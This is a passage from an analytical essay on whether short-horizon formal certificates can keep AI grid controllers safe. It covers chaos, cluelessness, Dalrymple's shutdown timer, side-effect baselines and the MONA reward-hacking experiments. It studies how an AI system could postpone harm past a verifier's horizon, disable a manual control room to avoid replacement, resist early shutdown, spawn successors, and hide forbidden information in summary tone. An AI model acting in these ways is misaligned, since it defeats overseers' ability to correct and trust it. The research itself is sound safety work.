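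A gradual shift of decisions to machines offers no comparable place to intervene. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover. A company may have good reasons for handing over each decision, so a verifier that examined the decisions one at a time might have no reason to refuse any. In the revised thesis, Ammann therefore treats the danger as a matter for institutions and asks how people can keep their current means of holding those institutions to account.

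Experts have not settled how much of the total risk takes each form. In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of formal-methods experts on how important and tractable possible work is. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the underlying question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. That question concerns network limits and verified software much more than gradual loss of control. Even work that experts consider important and tractable might address only a small share of catastrophic risk.

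Broader surveys have the same limitation. In IAPS's *Expert Survey*, 53 specialists rated parts of a list of 105 research areas on importance and tractability. Their ratings can help a funder choose between projects, but they don't measure how much danger each project would remove.

Other surveys cover the danger itself. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, describes a survey in which nearly half the respondents had worked for the US Defense Department. A single probability of losing control combines a sudden attack with a slow handover, although short certificates might help greatly with one and hardly at all with the other. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 111 national security experts named speed and legal frameworks as the greatest obstacles to dealing with AI-driven threats. Their concern about speed supports having automatic checks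 that can act before a committee meets, but it does not show that most catastrophic risk is fast.

To estimate that share, researchers would have to find the earliest measurable step in each of a range of scenarios and judge how easily an attacker or an AI system could avoid that step. Past attacks and security exercises provide some of the data for power grids, and tests of screening tools provide some for DNA orders. For the gradual transfer of decisions, researchers would first need to agree on what to measure.

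## Whether unpredictable long-run effects are a danger

Nobody could bound in detail all the effects an AI system's actions will have ten years from now, because small actions can change the distant future in unpredictable ways. The same is true of everything people do, so critics who want longer guarantees have to show which unpredictable effects are dangerous and whether a longer guarantee could exclude them.

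### How quickly small errors grow

A system has sensitive dependence on initial conditions if two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different states. Roughly speaking, mathematicians call such a system chaotic if its states also stay within bounds.

A simple example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. If two starting numbers differ by a millionth, the difference doubles at each step, and after about 20 steps it is as large as the whole range. The rule contains no randomness, so forecasts fail only because nobody can measure the starting number exactly.

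In a typical chaotic system, a small error ε₀ grows to about ε₀e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the growth rate. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast stays useful for roughly

t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀).

The predictability time is how long an initial error takes to grow to the largest tolerable size. It increases only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurements extend it very little. If the initial error is a millionth of the tolerable one, it reaches that limit after about 20 doublings, and measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about 10 more. If errors double every day, that extends the forecast from 20 days to 30.

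The formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate, but in the atmosphere an error in the position of a thundercloud grows faster than an error in a large weather system. Suppose the last doubling before a forecast becomes useless takes three days, and each earlier doubling takes 20% less time than the one after it. The forecast can then never stay useful for more than 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15 days, however small the initial error. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller would extend a forecast of 20 doublings by less than four hours. Some meteorologists reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this stronger limit, which Edward Lorenz described in 1969.

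### Evidence from weather forecasting

The usual estimate that weather is predictable for about two weeks goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model doubled in five days. Later studies with physics-based models put the limit at 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tried to forecast further ahead with GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model. They ran it from a reconstruction of the atmosphere at a past date, compared the forecast with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error after ten days by an average of 86%. In 61 cases, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of later weather. Forecasts of large-scale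 pressure patterns then kept some skill for 33 days and practically useful skill for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used the weather that the model was supposed to predict. The adjustments also corrected some of GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

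Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly, making the atmosphere more predictable than most meteorologists believe. Another possible explanation is that chaos let the fitting procedure steer GraphCast a long way with tiny adjustments, since small differences between two runs double about once a day and grow roughly a billionfold in 30 days. Fitting longer periods did require finer and finer adjustments, and the 32-day fits needed more precise arithmetic. On the other hand, Vonich and Hakim adjusted only about 1.6% as many numbers as they were trying to match, and every attempt succeeded. The experiment shows that good starting states exist for GraphCast, but forecasters still have no way to find them in advance.

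Machine-learned models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues trace much of these models' accuracy to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The models learn the average effect of those processes but not their rapid error growth. Pangu-Weather has four neural networks, which predict in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, and small errors grew slowly. The one-hour network gave skilful forecasts for only 2.0 days, and small errors grew much as they do in physics-based models. The one-hour network also has to run 24 times as often, so its own mistakes have more chances to add up.

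A test on a simplified chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones gives clearer evidence. A network that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than one that saw everything, but its errors grew at only about an eighth of the true rate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards, which should be practically impossible because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. The networks did this with some skill for 6.5 days, which is another sign that they had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

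*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models that each produce many alternative forecasts. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should. But at a scale of about 400 kilometres, the initial spread among forecasts from one model, NeuralGCM-ENS, was less than a tenth of that in a leading physics-based system, and it remained smaller throughout the five-day test. All the runs started from a single date in June 2021, so other weather conditions might give different results.

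An accurate forecast with too little spread is worse for a verifier than a vague one, because its range of possibilities may not include what happens. With errors as large as those in today's measurements, forecasts from machine-learned and physics-based models spread out at similar rates. The problem of too little spread is greatest when someone uses a learned model to estimate how much further ahead better instruments would let people forecast.

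### Averages that stay predictable

The doubling rule shows that averages can be predictable even when details are not. A forecaster who knows the starting number to within a millionth cannot tell whether the number after 50 steps is above or below one half. But for nearly every starting point, between 45% and 55% of the numbers over 1,000 steps will be below one half.

Climate is similar. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London on a particular day next January, but January will almost certainly be colder than July. The averages depend on sunlight, geography and the composition of the air, and hardly at all on the exact state of the atmosphere today. Scientists can therefore estimate the effect of more carbon dioxide without forecasting individual storms.

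A coarse quantity can still be unpredictable. Whether the number is above one half at step 50 has only two possible answers, yet it is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Designers choosing observables for a certificate need quantities that average over many roughly independent events or that some mechanism keeps within bounds. Total electricity demand usually qualifies. Bank withdrawals also look regular for years, but they stop being independent when a rumour leads many depositors to withdraw at once.

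A chaotic system can still have permanent guarantees. The numbers in the doubling rule always stay between 0 and 1. Lorenz's three-equation model of convection, published in 1963, is chaotic, but a short calculation shows that its variables never leave a certain region once inside. That region is an invariant, so a verifier could certify that the system will stay there forever without predicting where in the region it will be.

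A learned model could match current averages and still mispredict how an AI system's actions would change them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI models trained on climate simulations can closely reproduce the simulations' main statistics. But simplified data-driven models with missing variables have failed to reproduce how a system responds to outside changes.

### Cluelessness in ethics

Philosophers have a related debate about whether unforeseeable consequences make it impossible to know which acts are right. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman raised this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, not knowing that she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Even trivial acts can have such effects, because a slight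 change in when people meet changes which children they conceive, and the differences multiply over generations. An act's foreseeable consequences are then a tiny part of the total.

A common reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. The bandit had no more reason to fear that the woman's descendants would include a tyrant than to hope they would include someone who prevented a tyranny. Lenman doubted that ignorance justifies treating the possibilities as equally likely. He also thought foreseeable effects give only a weak reason to act if they are such a small part of what matters.

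Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts the reply for some decisions but not for others. Helping someone across a road may change the identities of people born centuries later, but for any story in which helping leads to disaster, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks people can reasonably ignore such effects. Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons to expect the long-run effects to favour each option and no clear way to weigh those reasons. For example, paying for mosquito nets saves children from malaria, but it may also change population growth and how much people expect from their governments, and these changes could be good or bad for later generations. Unlike the stories about helping someone across a road, the arguments on each side don't come in equally plausible pairs, so they may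 not cancel.

Tyler Cowen argued in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006) that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue even when the distant future is extremely uncertain. His argument is convincing for preventing a massacre, but less so for choosing between two good charities. Andreas Mogensen considered such a choice in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better in expectation under every distribution in the set. If the set is wide enough to reflect how little we know about indirect effects, the rule may not even favour a charity that prevents malaria over one that grants wishes to sick children.

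The maximality rule permits an action unless some alternative is better under every model being considered. A verifier facing Knightian uncertainty is stricter, because it approves an action only if that action is acceptable under every model in its set. When long-run effects are deeply uncertain, the maximality rule permits almost every action and the verifier approves almost none, so neither helps anyone decide what to do.

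When an AI system runs a power grid, choosing between two nearly identical dispatches at noon is a case of simple cluelessness. Letting the system run the grid for twenty years is a case of complex cluelessness, because it could systematically affect investment, operators' skills and political power, and nobody knows which effects would dominate.

### Why a limit on all long-run influence cannot guide a choice

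Suppose a specification requires a high probability that no severe blackout ever happens. If storms alone cause a severe blackout in 1% of years, the chance of avoiding one for 300 years is about 5%, whatever the AI system does this hour. No dispatch meets the requirement, and switching the AI system off doesn't meet it either.

A designer might instead forbid only disasters that would not have happened if the AI system had acted differently. Let A and B be two safe dispatches that make a power station release slightly different amounts of heat. By next year, that difference will have changed the weather everywhere. Take 1,000 towns, each with a 1% chance of a severe storm next year under either dispatch. Once the two courses of weather have separated, a storm hits a given town under A but not under B with probability

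0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

So A and B each bring storms to about ten towns that the other would have spared. Each dispatch therefore violates the specification when compared with the other. Doing nothing is no better, because it also leads to storms that A or B would have prevented.

Using inaction as the standard of comparison removes the contradiction only by definition. Inaction always passes, since it cannot differ from itself, and every other action fails. The specification would reject a dispatch that keeps hospitals supplied for the same reason it rejects an attack on the grid. If the designer chose dispatch A as the standard instead, A would pass and inaction would fail, even though neither action's effect on the weather had changed. A specification can guide a choice only if it distinguishes between kinds of influence.

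### Random and steered influence

Influence is random if it changes which outcomes happen without changing how likely they are. In the storm example, each town's risk is 1% under either dispatch, so expected harm is the same. Influence is steered if an AI system picks an action because of where it will lead. There is also influence that shifts the probabilities without anyone intending it, as when a grid's operators lose their skills. For an event E, the difference

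P(E | A) − P(E | B)

is zero when the influence is purely random, and can be large when it is steered or has a steady side effect. A specification that limits this difference for a few important events can approve useful actions, even though each of them will change the weather. The limit still requires a model that gets the probabilities right.

Random long-run effects are no reason to demand a longer guarantee, but steady side effects are a concern. A verifier can't bound them when nobody knows their direction, so people have to watch for them and stay able to change course.

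A chaotic system can be steered, but the controller normally has to keep measuring and correcting. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can hold such a system near a chosen repeating pattern. A controller that acts once and then stops can aim its effects only as far ahead as it can predict. The weather would therefore be a poor way for an AI system whose access ends after an hour to cause a planned disaster next year, though other ways of delaying harm do not depend on chaos.

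### Useful actions with butterfly effects

Dalrymple relied on a penalty for departures from a world without powerful AI, combined with Knightian uncertainty about human behaviour. In the discussion under *A list of core AI safety problems*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety and philosophy, asked how anyone would define such a departure. The AI system must do many things that have "butterfly effects on the future" to achieve its goals, so the design has to allow these side effects while still forbidding propaganda.

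Another reader admitted to having no direct answer, but suggested that an AI system might not need propaganda if governments had already agreed to follow its plans and automation made those plans less dependent on motivated people. Those conditions would make manipulation less useful, but the reader did not explain how to measure the departure.

Dai's question exposes a gap in the proposal. Suppose the model represents a person by a rule that turns everything reaching them into a response, and allows every possible rule. If the AI system changes nothing that reaches the person, their response is the same under every rule and the penalty is zero, which is why leaving people alone looks attractive. But repairing a water pump changes the traffic, the noise and eventually the weather, so it slightly changes what reaches almost everyone. Some of the permitted rules turn that slight change into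 a completely different response, so the worst-case penalty for the repair is as large as for a propaganda campaign.

A designer could avoid this by assuming that people respond in much the same way to imperceptibly different circumstances, or by counting only effects that travel through chosen channels, such as messages and prices. Either approach would let the AI system repair the pump, but would also bring back some of the assumptions about human behaviour that Knightian uncertainty was supposed to remove.

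### When an AI system predicts better than the verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that chaotic dynamics make adequate world models impossible. They reply in part that a model can include uncertainty about itself, which the verifier then takes into account. In a chaotic system, the range of possible details widens until it covers everything the system can do. Guarantees about an average or an invariant can remain useful even when guarantees about a particular day's weather become useless.

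They also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must operate in a world predictable enough to model. This is a good answer to the fear that an AI system might use hurricanes no one could forecast in its plans, because the AI system could not forecast them either. The answer is weaker if the AI system predicts better than the verifier does, because the AI system could have a good model even if engineers have none they can check.

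The most accurate weather models are not the ones whose workings engineers can best inspect. Machine-learned models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues say that the sources of the learned models' accuracy are poorly understood.

The predictability formula gives the size of the advantage. If the AI system's initial error is ε_A and the verifier's is ε_V, and both have otherwise equally good models, the AI system can see further ahead by

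(1/λ) ln(ε_V/ε_A).

If an AI system's measurements are a thousand times more precise than the verifier's, it can predict a process whose errors double daily about ten days further ahead, because a thousandfold difference is about ten doublings. During those extra days, the system can choose between outcomes that look equally random to the verifier.

An AI system that can predict effects the verifier can't can undermine a certificate, even when the certificate's probabilities are correct given what the verifier knows. Suppose the verifier can approve any of 1,000 dispatches, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout. The chance that at least one of them would cause a blackout is up to 0.1%. If an AI system were trying to cause a blackout and could tell which dispatch would do it, it could choose that one, making the real risk up to a thousand times the certified one. More generally,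 with k available actions that each have a risk of at most δ, the risk can be as high as kδ.

Knightian uncertainty protects against this if the set of models includes a model in which the chosen dispatch is the bad one. The verifier would then refuse that dispatch, but might have to refuse the other 999 as well. Another solution is to lower the permitted risk for each dispatch to δ/k, which is practical only when there are few options. Engineers could also give the verifier the AI system's measurements, if they can make sure the system has not withheld or altered any.

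Alternatively, a trusted program could draw up the list of dispatches without the AI system's help and pick one at random, which would bring the risk back to one in a million. This would prevent the AI system from using its better predictions to cause a blackout, but also from using them to choose the best dispatch.

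## Whether harm can be postponed until after the certified period

An AI system that predicts further ahead than its verifier could choose actions that cause harm after the certified period ends. It has a reason to look for such actions only if its objective depends on what happens after that period, so the risk of postponed harm depends on the objective as well as on the length of the period.

### The specification's horizon and the optimizer's horizon

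An optimizer searches for the actions that score best on some objective. Its horizon is the period over which results count towards that score. The specification's horizon is the period over which the verifier checks effects. Designers write the specification, so they can set its horizon exactly. They can influence the optimizer's horizon only through training, and may not be able to tell whether the training worked.

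Suppose an AI system can choose between two plans for running a grid over the next hour. Plan A scores 10 points during the hour. Plan B scores 9, because it also takes the manual control room offline for an unnecessary upgrade that will last for weeks. Operators would then struggle to replace the AI system, so it can expect another 50 points over those weeks, compared with 20 under plan A. Both plans keep the frequency and line loads within limits, and an hourly verifier approves both. The system chooses plan A, by 10 points to 9, if its objective ends with the hour, but plan B, by 59 to 30, if its objective includes the following weeks.

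| | The objective ends with the period | The objective extends beyond the period |
|---|---|---|
| The specification ends with the period | Later harm can occur as a side effect, but the AI system gains nothing by arranging it. | The AI system can gain by arranging later harm, and the verifier does not look for it. |
| The specification covers later effects | The verifier looks for later harm that the AI system has no reason to arrange. | The AI system can gain by arranging later harm, but only through a plan that the verifier wrongly approves. |

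A short specification is most dangerous when the system has long-term aims. Plan B is steered influence because the system chooses it for its later effects, and the certificate does not limit effects after the hour. Lengthening the specification would help, but it would bring back the difficulty of predicting far ahead, and the system would still have a reason to search for errors in the world model. Requiring each period to end in a recoverable state would rule out plan B, provided the model included the control room.

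Supporters of short certificates therefore need the AI system's objective to cover only a short period as well. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes one such design, BoMAI. The AI system works in a closed room and chooses its actions only to earn reward within the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode. Power over the outside world is useless to the system because its rewards for the episode are final before any plan to gain that power could succeed.

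The system acts on its own world model, however, so the model also has to predict that outside power is useless. The model's predictions become accurate for actions the system takes, which should eventually make the system unambitious, but this is less reassuring about actions it has never tried. A grid controller also can't work in a closed room, because each of its outputs immediately changes the outside world.

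### How the shutdown timer works

Dalrymple's shutdown timer limits how far ahead the AI system optimizes without requiring a closed room. The system earns reward for a fixed number of steps, receives a large penalty if it is still running when they end, and receives no reward or penalty after that.

Let the task last τ steps, with a reward between r_min and r_max at each step. The best and worst possible totals for the task then differ by

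D = τ(r_max − r_min).

The penalty for running late is C × D, where C is greater than 1. Dalrymple proved that the policy with the highest expected total shuts down on time with probability at least 1 − 1/C, provided that some policy is certain to shut down on time.

The proof compares the best policy with one that is certain to stop on time. Let q be the probability that the best policy fails to stop on time. The best policy's expected total is then at most τr_max − qCD. The policy that is certain to stop has an expected total of at least τr_min, which equals τr_max − D. The best policy's total must be at least as high, so qCD is at most D, and q is at most 1/C.

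For a grid controller that earns between 0 and 1 point a minute for an hour, D is 60. If C is 1,000, the penalty is 60,000 points. Even a 1% chance of running late would lower the controller's expected score by 600 points, ten times the most it could earn from the whole task.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had earlier tried to design a shutdown button that gives an AI system no reason to stop people from pressing it or to make them press it, but they did not find a satisfactory design. The timer avoids this problem because the deadline arrives whatever the system does. The system also has no reason to tamper with its clock, since a wrong clock could make it run late and incur the penalty.

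A system with a time limit may still resist people who want to stop it before the deadline, so the limit does not replace a shutdown button. Dalrymple's example is a robot with ten minutes to fold laundry. Taking over the world would take at least a day, so the robot gains nothing by starting. But if it could protect itself from an early shutdown in two minutes, it would lose only a fifth of its working time. This would be worthwhile if the robot thought there was more than a 20% chance that someone would switch it off at the start.

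The timer also suits only limited tasks. Dalrymple noted that a system with enough time and enough possible actions to save the world could also take control of it. The system might then do lasting damage before the deadline.

### Objections to the timer

No real machine can be certain to shut down. Suppose the most reliable policy still fails with probability ε. The proof then gives

q ≤ ε + 1/C,

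so the guarantee survives with a slightly higher chance of failure. But the remaining risk could give the system a reason to keep some influence after its own shutdown, for example by leaving behind another program that would switch it off if the first attempt failed. Removing the risk is worth εCD to the system. With ε at one in a million and C at 1,000, that is only 0.06 points for the grid controller. If the designer raises C to a million to make shutdown more reliable, it becomes 60 points, as much as the whole task.

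Dalrymple guessed that with a moderate penalty, the system would lose more than it gained by building a second program. One reader replied that a system that has finished its task early has no better use for its remaining time, so it would pursue even tiny gains. Dalrymple agreed that making the system use as little energy as possible once it has reached its maximum score might help. Capping the score at a reasonable probability of success, as Dalrymple proposed elsewhere, would serve the same purpose.

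Another objection is that a system unsure of the time might continue working in case its clock is fast. Suppose it believes with probability u that the period has not ended. Staying on can gain it at most uD, but carries an expected penalty of (1 − u)CD. With C at 1,000, staying on is worthwhile only if u is above 99.9%. Doubt about the time would therefore usually make the system stop early, which on a grid would be a nuisance but not a disaster if the backup works.

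Successors are harder to deal with. A system that builds another AI system has no reason to give it a time limit. It may have no reason to build one without a limit either, but the timer does not penalise it for doing so. If shutting down means only that the original program has stopped, the system can pass the test while a copy continues elsewhere. Detecting every possible copy would be difficult, so it is safer to prevent the system from starting any new programs, a restriction engineers can check in the surrounding software.

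John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that a system with short-term aims can trade with others whose aims are long-term. The laundry robot might create a long-lived AI system that gathers resources, and promise those resources to anyone who helps it fold laundry now. Dalrymple accepted the objection and said that the timer doesn't prevent such trades, but only avoids giving the system additional long-term motives of its own. Another reader added that a series of short-lived agents could trade with one another in a way that made the whole network seek power over the long term.

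On a grid, an electricity trader might offer cheap reserve power this hour in return for favourable treatment next month. A controller that can only send dispatch instructions could not sign such a contract, but it might learn that favouring one company brings cheaper power. Limiting the system's communications reduces this risk but does not remove it.

A system trained to imitate people may also copy their long-term planning, including how they gain and keep power. A controller trained to imitate an electric utility's managers might learn to make itself hard to replace because managers sometimes do. This concern applies to many current systems, because large language models start by learning to imitate human text.

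The most serious objection is that the proof applies to the policy with the highest possible score, while training usually finds only an approximation of it. A learned policy might do well in every training episode while pursuing an aim with no time limit, and behave differently only in unfamiliar conditions. Dalrymple considered this the main obstacle to using the timer in practice, and later answered that formal verification would prevent such failures.

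A verifier that checks only a policy's effects on a grid over one hour will approve a policy with long-term aims if nothing goes wrong within that hour. A specification covering a short period therefore cannot establish that the system's objective is short-term. Designers would need separate evidence for that, from the system's training or its internal workings.

### How selection can create long-term behaviour

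Training that rewards only immediate results can still produce a system that acts for the long term. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent played each round against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowered its reward in the current round and raised it in the next. Training counted only the current round, so the agent should always have defected.

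Basic learning algorithms behaved as intended, though a common one, Q-learning, sometimes did not. This changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Because this training compared results after many rounds, it favoured learners that had cooperated with their future selves. In a simulated news service, it also produced recommenders that changed users' interests sooner and by larger amounts.

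They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so it can't benefit later from changes it has made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

A company that renews certificates could create a similar outer process by accident. Suppose it trains several grid controllers to optimize only for the next hour, compares their records each month and keeps the best. A controller that happens to discourage operators from intervening may perform better in later hours and so have a better monthly record. The company would then keep it because of a long-term effect that the hourly training ignored. To avoid this, the company would have to consider how each controller achieved its record as well as how good the record was.

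### Drift across renewals

Like the skills of a grid's operators, other safety margins can shrink a little in every certified period without any attempt to postpone harm. Suppose a grid has a margin of spare capacity, and the specification allows each hour to end with 0.1% less margin than it began with. If every hour uses the full allowance, the fraction left after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, is

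0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

The total loss depends on whether the hourly changes go in the same direction. If each hour were equally likely to raise or lower the margin by 0.1%, the typical change after 1,000 hours would be only about 3%. Losing 63% requires a side effect that steadily lowers the margin, or a system that uses its allowance to lower it every hour. A system with long-term aims could do this deliberately.

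A designer can prevent this by limiting the cumulative loss in one of several ways:

- A fixed floor, which would also protect operators' skills, keeps the margin above 90% of its original value. Here it would take effect after 105 hours.
- A budget adds up the losses from all periods and allows a total of 10% of the original margin. Once the system has used the budget, the verifier approves only actions that cause no further loss.
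- A shrinking allowance starts at 0.1% of the original margin and falls by 1% each hour. The total can then never exceed 10%, however many periods follow.
- A restoration rule lets the margin fall during the day but requires it to return to its original level by midnight.

A floor or a restoration rule suits batteries, which discharge and recharge every day. A budget that counted only discharge would soon run out, even if the batteries were full every morning. Budgets work better for permanent losses, such as wear on a transformer. A terminal safe set also prevents drift if its definition stays the same in every period.

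The record has to survive changes to the AI system. If each software update reset the floor to 90% of the current margin, ten updates could reduce the margin to 35% of its original value. The AI system must also be unable to alter the record.

The same problem affects AI systems that carry out long tasks. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI concluded that safeguards for such tasks have to judge whole sequences of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can lead to an unacceptable result.

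### Delayed side effects and the choice of baseline

A cumulative limit compares the present with some earlier or imagined state, called a baseline. Researchers examined the choice of baseline between about 2018 and 2021, when they were looking for ways to stop AI systems from causing unnecessary damage. A common proposal was to give the agent

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state),

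where d measures how far the two states differ and β sets the strength of the penalty.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in gridworlds, which are simple simulations on a small board. One baseline, the starting state, gave agents a reason to prevent changes they weren't causing. In one gridworld, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it.

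Another baseline was the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the start. It avoided the sushi problem but led to offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own useful work. For example, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would otherwise have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

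The stepwise baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had acted as before but done nothing in the latest step. It prevented both problems but can miss delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next comparison. When it later breaks, it also breaks in the baseline, so the comparison shows no difference. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulated the future after each action and after doing nothing, and compared the two. With this addition, the stepwise baseline worked well in their tests when the penalty measured how many options the agent had destroyed.

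*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later described a delayed harm that this method still handles badly. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The simulation predicts the broken vase as soon as the door opens, so the agent receives the penalty then, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The agent does have a reason to close the door if the baseline is a world in which it has done nothing since the start. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended that baseline for delayed effects.

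Hourly certificates can have the same weakness as the stepwise baseline. Suppose a dispatch leaves a transformer overheating, so that it will fail tomorrow. If the next certificate only compares a new dispatch with what would happen without it, the failure is already part of the baseline, and the system has no reason to cool the transformer. If the baseline starts before the first dispatch, the failure still counts as the system's own effect.

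The longer comparison, however, brings offsetting back. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) distinguishes good offsetting from bad. The agent should close the door, which it opened only to get to the shop, but should not put the vase back on the belt, because saving the vase was the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues suggested rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues objected that this would give the agent a new reason to avoid shutdown, since it would keep earning reward while it was running, and they considered offsetting an unsolved problem.

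Doing nothing can also be an unsafe baseline, for example in a hospital that has come to depend on its AI system. For a grid, a better baseline is what the backup controller would have done. Engineers would have to simulate that controller running the grid from the day the AI system took over, and the simulation would become less reliable every month.

The experiments were small. In the 2020 gridworlds, an exact version of the penalty with a baseline caused no side effects or interference, but it ran out of memory in a game with three boxes and three coins. A neural network approximation could handle that game but caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without a penalty. These tests are good evidence that a badly chosen baseline creates bad incentives, but they do little to show that any of the penalties would work on a national grid.

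### The MONA experiments

Later experiments shortened the optimizer's horizon directly. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose the action with the highest expected reward over the whole task. MONA counts only the immediate reward for each action, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

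The experiments used three environments to study reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In one environment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which its code could easily pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

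In another environment, a language model summarised a loan application and then made a decision using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

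The last environment was a gridworld in which the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. If the agent blocked the camera with one box, it could push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the optimizer's horizon, the agent began to block the camera. When they added errors to the overseer's judgements, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with large errors, there were some horizons at which the agent completed the task without blocking the camera.

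The overseer also has to judge in advance whether an action looks sensible, without using its actual results. In another loan experiment, approval instead depended on the decision that a fixed copy of a model made after reading the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because this led the copy to the rewarded answer. Even if the overseer judges actions in advance, the agent still has an incentive to mislead it about whether they are sensible.

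MONA can reduce performance, because an agent can't learn good long-term strategies if its overseer doesn't recognise their value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, in which developers could still usually detect and correct reward hacking.

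The evidence is encouraging but limited. Both tests with language models had only two steps, while a grid controller makes 60 decisions an hour. MONA also does not prevent harm that takes a single step, so a designer has to choose steps too small to cause a disaster. Shortening the horizon also does not always make an agent less able to exploit a long-term opportunity, because the agent may take the necessary first step by luck. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points over three steps, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

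Farquhar and colleagues also note that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. An AI system could still have long-term aims from an earlier stage of training, and an hourly verifier would not detect them until they affected something it measured.

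## Whether harm can pass through variables the specification leaves out

An AI system with no hostile aims, and no aims beyond the current hour, can still damage things that its specification omits. If it is trying to maximize one thing, it has a reason to take resources from anything that counts towards neither its score nor its certificate.

### How an omitted variable loses out

Suppose an AI system divides a power company's budget of ten units among reserve power, transformer maintenance and electricity for sale. The company now spends four units on reserve power and three on each of the others. The certificate requires at least four units for reserve power, which protects the grid's frequency, but the specification leaves out maintenance. The system's objective is to sell as much electricity as possible.

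| | Reserve power | Maintenance | Electricity for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The system maximises sales | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| The certificate requires five units of reserve power | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The certificate also requires two units of maintenance | 4 | 2 | 4 |

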